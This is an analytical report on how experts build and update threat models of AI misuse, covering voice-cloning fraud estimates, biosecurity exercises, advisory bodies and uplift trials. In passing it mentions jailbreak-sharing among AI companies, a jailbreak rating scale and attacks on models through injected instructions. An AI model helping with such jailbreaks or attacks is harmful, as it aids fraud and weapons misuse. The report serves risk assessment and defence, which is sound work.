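Suppose that half the companies in the example are careless and half are careful. At a careless company, the caller has a 0.5 chance of persuading the employee and then a 0.35 chance of moving the money. At a careful one, the chances are 0.1 and 0.05. The averages are 0.3 and 0.2, as in the table. But the chance of completing both steps is 0.175 at a careless company and 0.005 at a careful one, which averages 0.09, rather than the 0.06 that comes from multiplying the two averages. The chance of a successful attempt without AI is therefore 0.018, 50% higher than in the table. The table's figure is too low because an employee who has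 been fooled probably works for a careless company, where the later checks are weak too.

If the criminals can tell which companies are careless and call only those, the chance rises to 0.035, nearly three times the original figure, without any help from AI.

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) sorts the signs that make a caller believable into five types, including a familiar voice or face, a senior title and the apparent presence of colleagues. In a real fraud in Hong Kong in January 2024, the criminals used all five at once. Each probably made the others more convincing, so an expert who judged them one at a time would underestimate their combined effect. Companies can't rely on their staff to spot fakes either, since people do so only about 55.5% of the time.

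One remedy is to ask about "a company whose employee has already been fooled" instead of an average company. Another is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which, with probabilities for each factor given its causes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) applies this method to cyber risks and discusses voice cloning as one of them. The network handles dependence properly but needs many more estimates. Murray and colleagues usually choose steps that avoid dependence, which takes less work but succeeds only if they notice where it arises.

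### When attackers choose another route

A chain of steps describes one route, but criminals can choose among several. Suppose the same group could instead send fake supplier invoices, which needs no AI and has a 0.02 chance of success per attempt. That is higher than the chance for the telephone fraud without AI. If the group knows about this option, the cloned voice raises its best chance per attempt from 0.02 to 0.0288, a factor of 1.44 rather than 2.4.

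For the same reason, safeguards can look more effective than they are. Suppose companies start calling executives back on a known number before paying, and the chance of persuading an employee falls from 0.3 to 0.03. If criminals using AI make 30 attempts a year, expected successes from voice fraud fall from 0.864 to about 0.086. But if the criminals switch all 30 attempts to fake invoices, they can expect 0.6 successes. The new rule then prevents about 0.26 frauds a year, not the 0.78 calculated from the original chain. Calling back is still worth doing, but the companies also need to check their invoices.

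Published threat models can be too narrow. One AI developer worked with RAND, NIST and two other organisations on a threat model of biological and chemical misuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* praised the company for publishing it but noted that it covered only one route to harm.

### Testing the model

A red team can test the map by playing the attacker. In the second session of the outbreak workshop, each group pretended to be well-funded terrorists deciding whether to acquire the AI system it had proposed that morning. The groups found that this particular system would make their plans slower and more complicated than simpler methods would, although many people feared that such tools would help design pathogens. A more realistic danger was that someone would tamper with the system to produce false alarms, which could distract from a real attack or make officials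 stop trusting it.

In the third session, the groups looked for remedies. One group suggested telephoning the laboratory to confirm any alarming result, much as a company can call an executive back before paying. Batalis and colleagues think people spoke more frankly about misuse because they knew they could work on fixes afterwards. That impression is plausible, but the workshop had no comparison group to test it against.

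A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants work through an invented crisis. It shows what people would do, who would be in charge and what they would lack. It gives little evidence of how likely the crisis is, because the organisers have already decided that it happens.

Running the same exercise with different people shows which conclusions depend on who takes part. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise that the organisers ran six times in 1995, improving it as they went. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of exercise ten times with 119 participants, who responded to a simulated pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. The participants' advice depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI transforms biological threats or only adds to them, and whether it is better to restrict AI models or pursue particular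 attackers. A group building a threat model could ask its experts what evidence would settle those questions.

### Five exercises on AI and biology

Between February 2025 and March 2026, five meetings brought specialists together to discuss AI and biological threats. All five drew more on biosecurity expertise than the 2017 Oxford workshop did. Their organisers included NTI, RAND, Helena (which runs projects on global problems) and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which works on science and security policy.

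| Exercise | Participants | Design | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND–NTI, Paris, February 2025 | About 25 experts from government, industry and research | Questionnaires, then three guided sessions | Eight proposed actions |
| NTI–Munich Security Conference, February 2025 | 14 senior leaders and experts | A fictional pandemic in three stages | Views on six kinds of safeguard, and four recommendations |
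| FAS, Washington, June 2025 | More than 50 experts, including congressional staff | Three background papers and a roundtable | Three findings and five policy options |
| Helena–RAND, Washington, January 2026 | 22 people, including AI researchers, biosecurity experts and ethicists | Small teams, working on different parts of the problem | A set of plans for reducing the risk |
| Livermore, March 2026 | People from policy, the military, universities and industry | Nine panels | An unclassified summary |

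RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that the Paris participants wanted to move from discussing broad scenarios to using "if-then" rules. These rules tie safeguards to test results, as AI companies' capability thresholds do, and can work even if nobody can estimate the full risk. But the group did not settle where the thresholds should be. NTI reported that technical experts still needed to agree on which abilities would be unacceptable, and that policymakers would then have to support the definitions.

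In the Munich exercise's scenario, terrorists used AI tools to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. O'Prey and Teran report that no participant favoured waiting to see what would happen. The participants judged each safeguard by how well it would work, whether it was feasible and how much it would hold back science. They liked managed access best and controls on training data least, because so much biological data is already public. They hardly discussed private data or data that researchers have yet to collect, so the value of controlling those remains an open question. They disagreed sharply about penalties, and some thought codes of conduct might be "security theater". The participants thought the developers of biological AI tools should take the lead on safeguards. Two participants came from a DNA synthesis company, but none was listed with a company that trains leading general-purpose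 AI models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes the federation's roundtable, where participants agreed on layered defences, so that DNA screening or an early warning system might still work when the safeguards on an AI model fail. They could not say how much uplift AI gives someone trying to cause biological harm. One participant complained that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models made in 2022.

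Participants in the Helena–RAND workshop focused on how to respond to the danger rather than on how large it was. Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* that the teams wrote down what each measure would depend on, how it might fail and who would be responsible. The plans were preliminary and did not settle the trade-offs that the teams identified.

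The Livermore participants were more doubtful about the threat itself. They thought most terrorists want visible attacks that they can claim, so disease would be a poor weapon for them. Apocalyptic groups are an exception, but they are few and small, and participants expected a usable biological weapon to remain too difficult for them even with AI. Participants could not explain why states have so rarely used such weapons. They also did not resolve the argument between optimists, who thought fear was holding biotechnology back, and pessimists, who wanted safeguards built in before bad actors could get new tools.

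The Munich and Livermore groups disagree less than they seem to. The fictional terrorists in the Munich exercise wanted mass death and had plenty of money and trained virologists. Livermore participants thought that real groups might have the motive or the means, but hardly ever both. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both to some extent but failed to make a working biological weapon before its nerve gas attack in 1995. The important questions are therefore how many groups like Aum there will be, and whether AI would get one of them past the point where Aum failed. A numerical threat model would estimate the two separately. The Munich exercise gave no evidence on either, because its script assumed that such a group existed and succeeded.

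The five exercises are not all independent, because RAND or NTI helped to organise three of them and a RAND scientist took part in the Munich exercise. Most were also single meetings, whereas *Beyond the Binary* recommends that specialists work with government AI institutes over a longer period. NTI has moved some way towards this with two online working groups, which involved more than 50 experts in total, according to Teran in *Risky Business*.

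### Deciding what to publish

A full threat model shows where the defences are weakest, so it can be an information hazard. Participants in the FAS roundtable suggested publishing general findings while sharing sensitive details through protected channels, which could mean a public report with a restricted annex. The report can give the question, definitions, broad steps, range of estimates and disagreements, while the annex holds exact weaknesses and anything a company or government supplied in confidence. In the payment fraud example, the report could state that banks' checks vary, and the annex could name the banks with the weakest checks.

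The organisers should decide who may read the annex before the first session, because people will not share secrets without knowing who will see them. The organisers can also limit what each person learns, for example by having separate teams work on different steps, but then fewer people can spot a mistake in the whole chain.

Security clearances cause a similar difficulty. At Livermore, people from industry said that classification kept them from data they needed. Officials who have seen secret intelligence may know that an estimate is wrong but be unable to explain why, so their colleagues must either take their word for it or ignore them. Governments can sometimes help by releasing more information. One Livermore participant cited the US State Department's reports on chemical weapons, which inform the public without revealing classified details.

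Companies hold some of the best evidence of attempted misuse, but publishing it could embarrass them or help their competitors. The Paris participants wanted ways to share information while protecting privacy. For instance, each bank could report its number of attempted frauds and its losses to a neutral organisation, which would publish only the totals. These would fill in the attempts row of the table, which outsiders can hardly guess.

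The report should also make clear whose conclusions it contains. O'Prey and Teran state that the recommendations from the Munich exercise are their own, and the FAS policy options do not imply any participant's endorsement. The Livermore summary is less clear. In its opening list of conclusions, technical barriers to biological weapons "seem low", but the panel on terrorism found them too high for individuals and small apocalyptic groups. The summary also advises policymakers to follow the optimists, although the panels had not settled that argument. Publishing participants' private estimates without names would have shown how many people held each view.

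## How is a threat model kept up to date?

The parts of a threat model go out of date at different speeds. In the example of voice-cloning payment fraud, the criminals will still want money in ten years, but a bank may change its checks every year or two, and a new AI model can improve cloned voices overnight. Murray and colleagues designed their estimates so that organisers can replace the AI figures when a new system comes out. Somebody still has to make those updates, and after a single workshop the participants have usually gone back to their jobs.

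Even a regular survey can fall behind within weeks. NTI publishes horizon scans of AI and biology, which look for early signs of developments that could matter later. The second, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), covered developments up to 1 April 2026. The experts consulted saw steady refinement but no fundamental shift. Later that month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Teran added a section on "step-changes", which reports that, on a new bioinformatics test, Mythos solved 30% of the problems that a panel of experts had failed to solve.

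### What a continuing study needs

A standing body has continuing members, staff and a mandate to revisit a question. Experts tend to move on to newer subjects without such a mandate, and nobody collects evidence between meetings if there are no staff. Fixed review dates make the group look again even when nothing dramatic has happened, and a quiet period is a good time to notice that a danger has faded.

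The group also needs triggers for meeting early. Banks that share a threat model of voice fraud might review it every January, but meet within two weeks if a new tool fools most employees in a test or if one call costs a member more than $1 million.

Some triggers can give warning before a dangerous AI model exists. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a National Academies study requested by the Defense Department, recommended "if-then" monitoring of biological data. If someone collects a dataset that could be used to train a model in a worrying skill, officials should start watching for that skill. This approach makes sense because good biological data takes a long time to gather. But Teran reports that companies increasingly train their best tools on private data, so officials may not know that the dataset exists.

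A trigger also needs a level chosen in advance. Several of Teran's experts complained that the field produces test scores without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. The models of April 2026 show why this matters. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI companies support. In June he told a congressional subcommittee that the new models were on trend (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). In early 2025, researchers had forecast a best score of 87% on a software engineering test a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored about 80%, and Mythos scored 93%.

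Teran called the same models a step-change. A test that stops at 100% can hardly show a leap by models that already score 80%, so Meserole's figure doesn't settle the disagreement. Who is right matters little for a threat model, though. If the group has agreed to meet when a model can carry out a certain kind of attack, it should meet whether the model gained that ability suddenly or at the expected pace.

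Finally, the group needs access to new evidence and someone who is obliged to respond to its reports. The head of the OPCW, for example, replies formally to reports from the organisation's scientific advisers. If nobody has to reply, officials can ignore a correct warning without explaining why.

### JASON

JASON is a group of roughly 50 scientists who have advised the US government since 1960, according to Gizmodo. It began with physics and later took on subjects such as AI and health care. Members do much of their work together in the summer, studying questions from government agencies. Many hold security clearances, so they can study secret evidence without working for the officials whose projects they judge. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) recounts that they have sometimes criticized those projects harshly.

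JASON's independence depends partly on choosing its own members. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that then oversaw the group, tried to decide who could join. JASON refused and nearly closed. Physics World reports that the dispute ended when MITRE, a non-profit, took over the group's management and began answering to a more senior Pentagon office.

The Pentagon's contract for JASON expired on 31 March 2019, and the department decided not to renew it. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) reports that the decision became public at a congressional hearing on 9 April. Other agencies relied on the same contract to administer their JASON studies, so all the studies would have had to stop by the end of April. On 25 April the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, offered a similar contract for eight months.

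Congress then told the Pentagon to consult JASON "on an ongoing basis", including on "existential and technologically-amplified threats", but the Pentagon requested no money for the group in the next budget. According to FAS's *JASON Abides*, the House added $3 million for JASON's overheads to a bill that was about to pass in December 2020. By then the Pentagon was planning to invite bids to manage the group. JASON survived, and the National Science Foundation published the group's advice on research security in 2024. It is unclear on what terms JASON now works for the Pentagon.

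JASON would be well suited to checking a threat model that rests on secret evidence, but less suited to keeping one up to date, because it returns to a subject only when an agency commissions another study.

### The National Academies' standing committee

The US National Academies have a committee with continuing members and staff, but it focuses mainly on useful technology. According to the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Advances and National Security Implications of Transdisciplinary Biotechnology*, the committee helps security agencies find promising biotechnology, understand what might stop them from adopting it, and meet the people who make it. The government and a national commission on biotechnology sponsor the committee.

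The standing committee's archive lists 59 past events, and the September 2025 workshop on mirror life took place under its auspices. A separate temporary committee plans each workshop, and rapporteurs, rather than the standing committee, write up what the speakers said. According to the National Academies, another temporary committee, linked to the standing one, had the task of writing a short public report with a restricted addendum.

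This arrangement lets the National Academies respond to a new subject without first finding staff and contacts. However, the committee's mandate doesn't require it to maintain a threat model or to check whether its earlier workshops were right.

### Horizon scans and the International AI Safety Report

In *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, NTI promises a new scan every six months, covering the next three years. Each scan draws on published research, about 10 to 20 experts, and a working group that comments on the draft. NTI invites earlier participants back for continuity and adds new ones each time.

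The first scan drew on 21 experts consulted in late 2025 and came out in March 2026, so some of the evidence was already several months old. Its list of disagreements may be its most useful feature for later readers, because a later scan can check who was right. Teran records in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* that some experts found AI models trained on genomes revolutionary while others were underwhelmed. They also disagreed about whether progress depends on better data or better algorithms. Some thought that "we have all the data points we need", while others thought the data were too messy for AI to make great leaps.

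The second scan did some of this, reporting that laboratory automation had not yet brought the changes some people expected, and that specialised tools still beat large general models on certain biological tasks. It also concluded that events were going "largely as expected", but it did not score the first scan's predictions one by one. Regular scoring would show which kinds of forecast can be trusted.

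The *International AI Safety Report* is much larger and covers every major risk from general-purpose AI. Countries at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out on 3 February. As with the first edition, governments and international organisations nominated an advisory panel, which commented on drafts, but the experts had the final say over the content.

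That edition appeared two months before Mythos. Its organisers know that an annual report goes out of date quickly, and they also published shorter updates between the first two editions. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. It states that the panel gave only technical feedback and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy.

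Governments that disagree about regulation can probably support the same report more easily if it doesn't recommend policies. But without recommendations, the report also gives them no specific proposal to accept or reject. Because it summarises evidence on so many risks, it is better as a source for threat models than as a threat model itself.

### The government AI institutes

Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test new models, sometimes before release. CAISI succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, which wrote the draft guidance on threat profiles. According to Meserole, many leading developers have voluntary arrangements to share information with the US government, including CAISI.

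The institutes can quickly update the part of a threat model that covers what AI models can do. On 30 April 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the British institute published its assessment of what the model could do in cybersecurity. A version of GPT-5.5 had completed a complex attack on a simulated computer network. A group with a threat model of such attacks could have revised its estimates the same day.

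Developers also share unpublished test details with the institutes. But *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that testing before release sometimes happens under severe time pressure, and argues that a wider group of reviewers could improve the methods. Officials also need evidence from police, intelligence agencies and subject specialists to update the rest of a threat model.

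### The Frontier Model Forum's biology workstream

AI companies need to compare their threat models because they base their safeguards on them. If one company worries about a lone beginner and another about a trained team, they may choose different safeguards in response to the same test result. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* aims to give the companies a shared understanding of biological threat models, tests and safeguards.

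The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes "bi-monthly" meetings at which experts from inside and outside the companies discussed threat models, tests, thresholds and safeguards. The Forum published four short papers on biology between December 2024 and July 2025, but the next one devoted to biology did not appear until a year later.

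That paper, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), deals with AI agents that operate specialised biological software. It distinguishes between giving more people existing abilities and giving experts abilities they lacked. It considers non-experts, experts and, further ahead, AI systems that act with little human involvement.

Its main lesson for keeping threat models current is that two tools can be more dangerous together than separate tests of each would suggest. A new AI model may therefore make a threat model obsolete by making older software easier to use. The Forum recommends continuous reassessment, but sets no date for reviewing its own paper.

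Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), companies may publish their research questions, broad methods, main results and limitations. They share full threat models only with trusted groups, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. They should mostly withhold threat models for the gravest threats even from these groups. They keep specific weaknesses in an AI model private until they have fixed them or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed.

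These are sensible precautions against information hazards, but they leave the public unable to tell whether the companies have agreed on a threat model, when they last revised it or what changed. The Forum could publish the dates of revisions and the general reasons for them without revealing anything dangerous. Some experts it consulted wanted more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. That seems right, since such a claim does little to help an attacker and outsiders need evidence to check it.

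### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about dangers particular to the most advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them;
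- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The second category clearly covers a thief who tries to steal a model, but it may not cover a fraudster who uses one through an ordinary account. Records of such customers would be some of the best evidence for the "actor" part of a threat model.

Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, such as to improve tests, safeguards or incident plans. The lawyers had good reason to be careful. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of US competition law may deter rival companies from cooperating even when the public would benefit. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share, and on when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to government agencies.

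The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 states that in the first year members exchanged information in the agreed categories, including security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. They also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for dual-use requests. The Forum planned to try sharing information with AI companies outside its membership, and to set up further channels with governments and others where needed.

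The update contains no figures or cases, so outsiders can't tell how much each company contributed, how quickly warnings arrived or whether any warning stopped an attack. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", again without an example. The claim comes from the participants themselves, but it is plausible, because a company can block a jailbreak more easily once a rival has described it. The agreement's usefulness for threat models is harder to judge.

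The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for keeping this exchange separate from compulsory reports to the authorities. It warns that companies will tell one another less if each disclosure might create a legal duty to report. It proposes voluntary channels for near misses and early signs, and formal reports for serious incidents. The argument is reasonable for near misses, but it would be a poor reason for a company to keep a serious incident from a regulator after telling its rivals.

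### Access and independence

| Body | How often it reports | Who takes part | What they can see | Who is meant to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JASON | When an agency commissions a study | About 50 scientists | Secret material, if the study needs it | The agency that asked |
| National Academies' standing committee | After some events, on no fixed schedule | Continuing members and invited specialists | Mostly open material | US security agencies |
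| NTI's horizon scans | Every six months | 10 to 20 or so experts, plus a working group | Published work and what the experts will disclose | Policymakers, researchers and developers |
| *International AI Safety Report* | About once a year, with updates | Over 100 experts and a panel of nominees | Mainly published evidence | Governments |
| British and US institutes | Often around the release of a major model | Government staff | Some unreleased models and private test results | Developers and officials |
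| Frontier Model Forum's biology workstream | On no fixed schedule | Company staff and invited experts | Whatever members choose to share | Member companies |

None of these arrangements includes a general duty to reply publicly to reports, like the one that benefits the OPCW's advisers. A government could add one at little expense by promising to publish a reply to each report within, say, 90 days.

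The bodies that see the most private evidence usually depend on the people who hold it. The Forum's board consists of one executive from each member company, so it is unlikely to find that the members' own models are unsafe. The institutes are more independent, but if sharing is voluntary, a developer that disliked an assessment could share less next time. NTI and the *International AI Safety Report* can criticise whomever they like, but they have to rely more on claims they can't check. When Teran added the April 2026 models to the second scan, the risk ratings came from the companies' own documents.

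JASON offers a partial solution, because its sponsors choose the questions but not the members. In a similar body for AI, an outside institution could appoint a few experts with clearance to read the secret evidence. The body would also need several years of guaranteed funding, since JASON's clearances did not protect it when the Pentagon let its contract lapse.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hope to launch it by early 2027. It should have excellent access, but its independence will depend on who appoints its leaders and whether it can publish findings that a founding company dislikes.

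### When a group defends its first conclusions

People who have spent years warning of a danger, or calling it exaggerated, may find it hard to say that their view is out of date. A permanent group is especially prone to this because its members' reputations, and perhaps its funding, depend on what it said before.

NTI's scans show how hard the problem is to detect from outside. The first described rapid advances and concluded that they were outpacing governance. The second described mostly incremental advances, at least until April, and reached the same conclusion. Both may well be right, since even slow advances can outpace rules that hardly change. But Teran wrote both scans and co-wrote the report on the Munich exercise, which called for urgent action. Having a different author write every third or fourth scan would be a useful check.

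Bringing in new members helps only if they form their own views before hearing the group's. Organisers could give two or three newcomers the evidence without the old estimates, ask them to make their own, and then compare the two sets. Before each review, the group could also write down what evidence would make it lower an estimate. In the payment fraud example, it might agree to halve its estimate of the chance of persuading an employee if callback rules spread to most companies and losses fell for two years running.

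The Frontier Model Forum is trying something similar with a scale for rating how dangerous a cybersecurity jailbreak is. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* calls the scale version 1.0 and invites public comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum also plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. If they don't, the Forum will have to change the scale or explain why it hasn't, and outsiders will be able to compare the versions, which they can't do with the companies' private threat models.

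## How well does anticipating misuse work?

Building and updating a threat model takes a lot of work, and it is hard to tell what that work achieves. If no attack happens, the precautions may have prevented one, or nobody may have been planning one.

In December 2008, a commission created by the US Congress warned that, unless the world acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. No mass-casualty attack of that kind followed. The commission could hardly attribute this to decisive action, because in January 2010 it had given the US government an F for its readiness to respond to a biological attack. The forecast was probably too pessimistic, but the world may also have been lucky.

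Even 30 years without a catastrophe is weak evidence about how likely one is. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. At 0.3% a year, the chance of going 30 years without such an epidemic is 0.997<sup>30</sup>, or about 91%. At 1.5%, it is still about 64%. A fivefold increase in the risk could therefore go unnoticed for 30 years, as could the effect of a safeguard that reversed it.

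Researchers can learn more from people who did try to build weapons, from forecasts specific enough to check, and from experiments.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded the weapons programme that the treaty banned. It set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that appeared to make drugs and vaccines. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

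The treaty did not provide for inspectors who could look behind this front. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government said it suspected a breach of the treaty, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible for the Sverdlovsk deaths.

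The norm against biological weapons forced Soviet leaders to hide their programme and kept them from openly threatening anyone with it, but it did not stop a government that was willing to lie. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but without inspections it had no good way to prove that it had given them up. The Soviet case also shows that, in threat modelling, a lack of public evidence is a poor reason to assume that a state has no programme.

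Skills were hard to pass on even inside this huge organisation. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists, describes how a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan received written procedures for an anthrax weapon that another site already made. The plant still needed experienced staff from elsewhere and several years of work to produce the weapon.

### Aum Shinrikyo

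The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and several members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but as far as anyone knows, these attacks killed nobody. The anthrax that members sprayed from a Tokyo building in 1993 was a harmless strain used in vaccines.

The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its nerve agent killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed former members in prison. The team concluded that chemical weapons were probably easier for such a group than biological ones, that hands-on experience mattered a great deal, and that the cult's rigid hierarchy made it bad at judging its own progress.

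Money and a few science degrees were therefore not enough for Aum. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters of 2001, one experienced insider at an army laboratory did what the rich cult could not, which also suggests that practised skill is the scarcer resource. But these are only two cases, and some of Aum's failures came from gaps in knowledge that a good adviser might have pointed out. That is why people worry that AI could be such an adviser.

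The Japanese police also failed to anticipate Aum, mostly because they were slow to look at the right people. After the Matsumoto attack, they suspected a local man whose wife had been poisoned. By the end of 1994 they had found traces of nerve agent near the cult's compound, and they planned a raid for 22 March 1995, but the cult attacked the underground two days before that date. An earlier look at who was buying the chemicals would have helped the police more than a better account of the chemistry.

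### Checking the forecasts of 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* offers a fairer test than most warnings because it names specific kinds of attack. Brundage and colleagues looked five years ahead, to early 2023. The table compares their main examples with events up to 2026.

| Domain | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Phishing that is both personal and cheap | Criminals now use language models to write fluent, tailored messages |
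| Digital | Imitation of people's voices | The first well-known fraud came in 2019 |
| Digital | Automated hacking | In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model for most of the work in an espionage campaign |
| Digital | Attacks on AI systems through doctored inputs or training data | Attacks on AI systems became common, but many use ordinary written instructions |
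| Physical | More drone attacks, with AI doing some of the work | Drones transformed the war in Ukraine, though people pilot most of them |
| Physical | Swarms of thousands of tiny drones, and hijacked self-driving cars | No known attack |
| Political | Mass surveillance | China has used face recognition and data analysis to police Uyghurs, which it had begun to do before 2018 |
| Political | Fake audio and video, and targeted propaganda | Fakes appeared in several elections, with doubtful effects on the results |

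The forecasts were most accurate about imitation. Within about a year, criminals had cloned an executive's voice to steal money. Fake political recordings took longer to appear. One of a party leader circulated just before Slovakia's election in September 2023, and in January 2024 New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice and telling them not to vote in the primary. Researchers who studied the 2024 elections generally found little sign that such fakes changed a result.

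The predictions about physical attacks were the least accurate. Drones became as dangerous as Brundage and colleagues feared, but mainly because they were cheap; software that guides a drone to its target spread only later. The researchers had noted that much of robotics was advancing more slowly than other areas of AI.

A more general prediction, that AI would let more people carry out attacks, is still hard to check. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* notes that people have now misused AI for real attacks, but describes a "significant gap" in understanding how much AI helps less skilled attackers. To help fill that gap, RAND ran a randomised trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026, at the request of Britain's AI Security Institute.

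The 2018 report's omissions, which include biological and chemical weapons, matter as much as its wrong predictions. Its summary mentions manipulated video only as a political tool, but when the security firm Deeptrace counted deepfake videos online in 2019, 96% were pornographic. The report also describes "criminals training machines to hack", but most criminals have used general-purpose models that companies trained for general use. This omission is important because companies can monitor how those models are used, but they can't monitor a system that a criminal built.

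Overall, this is a good record for digital and political threats, but it is less impressive than the number of correct forecasts suggests. The forecasts included no probabilities and few dates, and anyone who lists enough possible attacks will be right about some of them. A forecast such as "a 60% chance of a voice-cloning theft above $1 million by 2021" would have been much more useful to a bank and easier to score.

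### A trial in a real laboratory

The history of Aum does not show whether AI could make up for missing experience. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the first attempts to find out. In 2023, three small groups of students with no scientific training asked chatbots about planning a biological attack and got worrying answers, but there was no comparison group using only the internet. RAND and OpenAI included that comparison in studies with 45 and 100 participants, respectively. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from AI, and neither tested laboratory work.

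*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small early pilot with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked at a laboratory bench. The largest published trial came two months later. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

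The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and received training only in safety and how to use AI. Their tasks represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that does not cause disease. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

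Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily be chance. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

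AI seemed to help people make progress. At 21 of the 22 stages tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through than of the other group. In the AI group, 69% grew cells to the required standard, compared to 55% of the others. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

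The organisers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and they simplified some of the tasks. A real attacker would have to find a place to work, buy supplies without attracting attention and put all the steps together, but might have more than eight weeks.

The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, helped fund the trial. The Forum promised in *Latest from the FMF* that an independent board would review the results and decide on their release. Each funder had a representative on that board, so it was not fully independent. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the main comparison was on record before the trial began, which would have made it hard to play down an inconvenient result.

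### What experts had predicted

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with predictions that 77 people made before the results were known. Seventeen of these people were virologists, 30 were biosecurity experts and 30 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
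|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the work was at first. Only 17 virologists took part, so the gap between the groups is uncertain. But nearly everyone expected AI to help more than it did. A threat model based on specialists' guesses about this step would have overstated the danger, which is a reason to include some good general forecasters on a panel.

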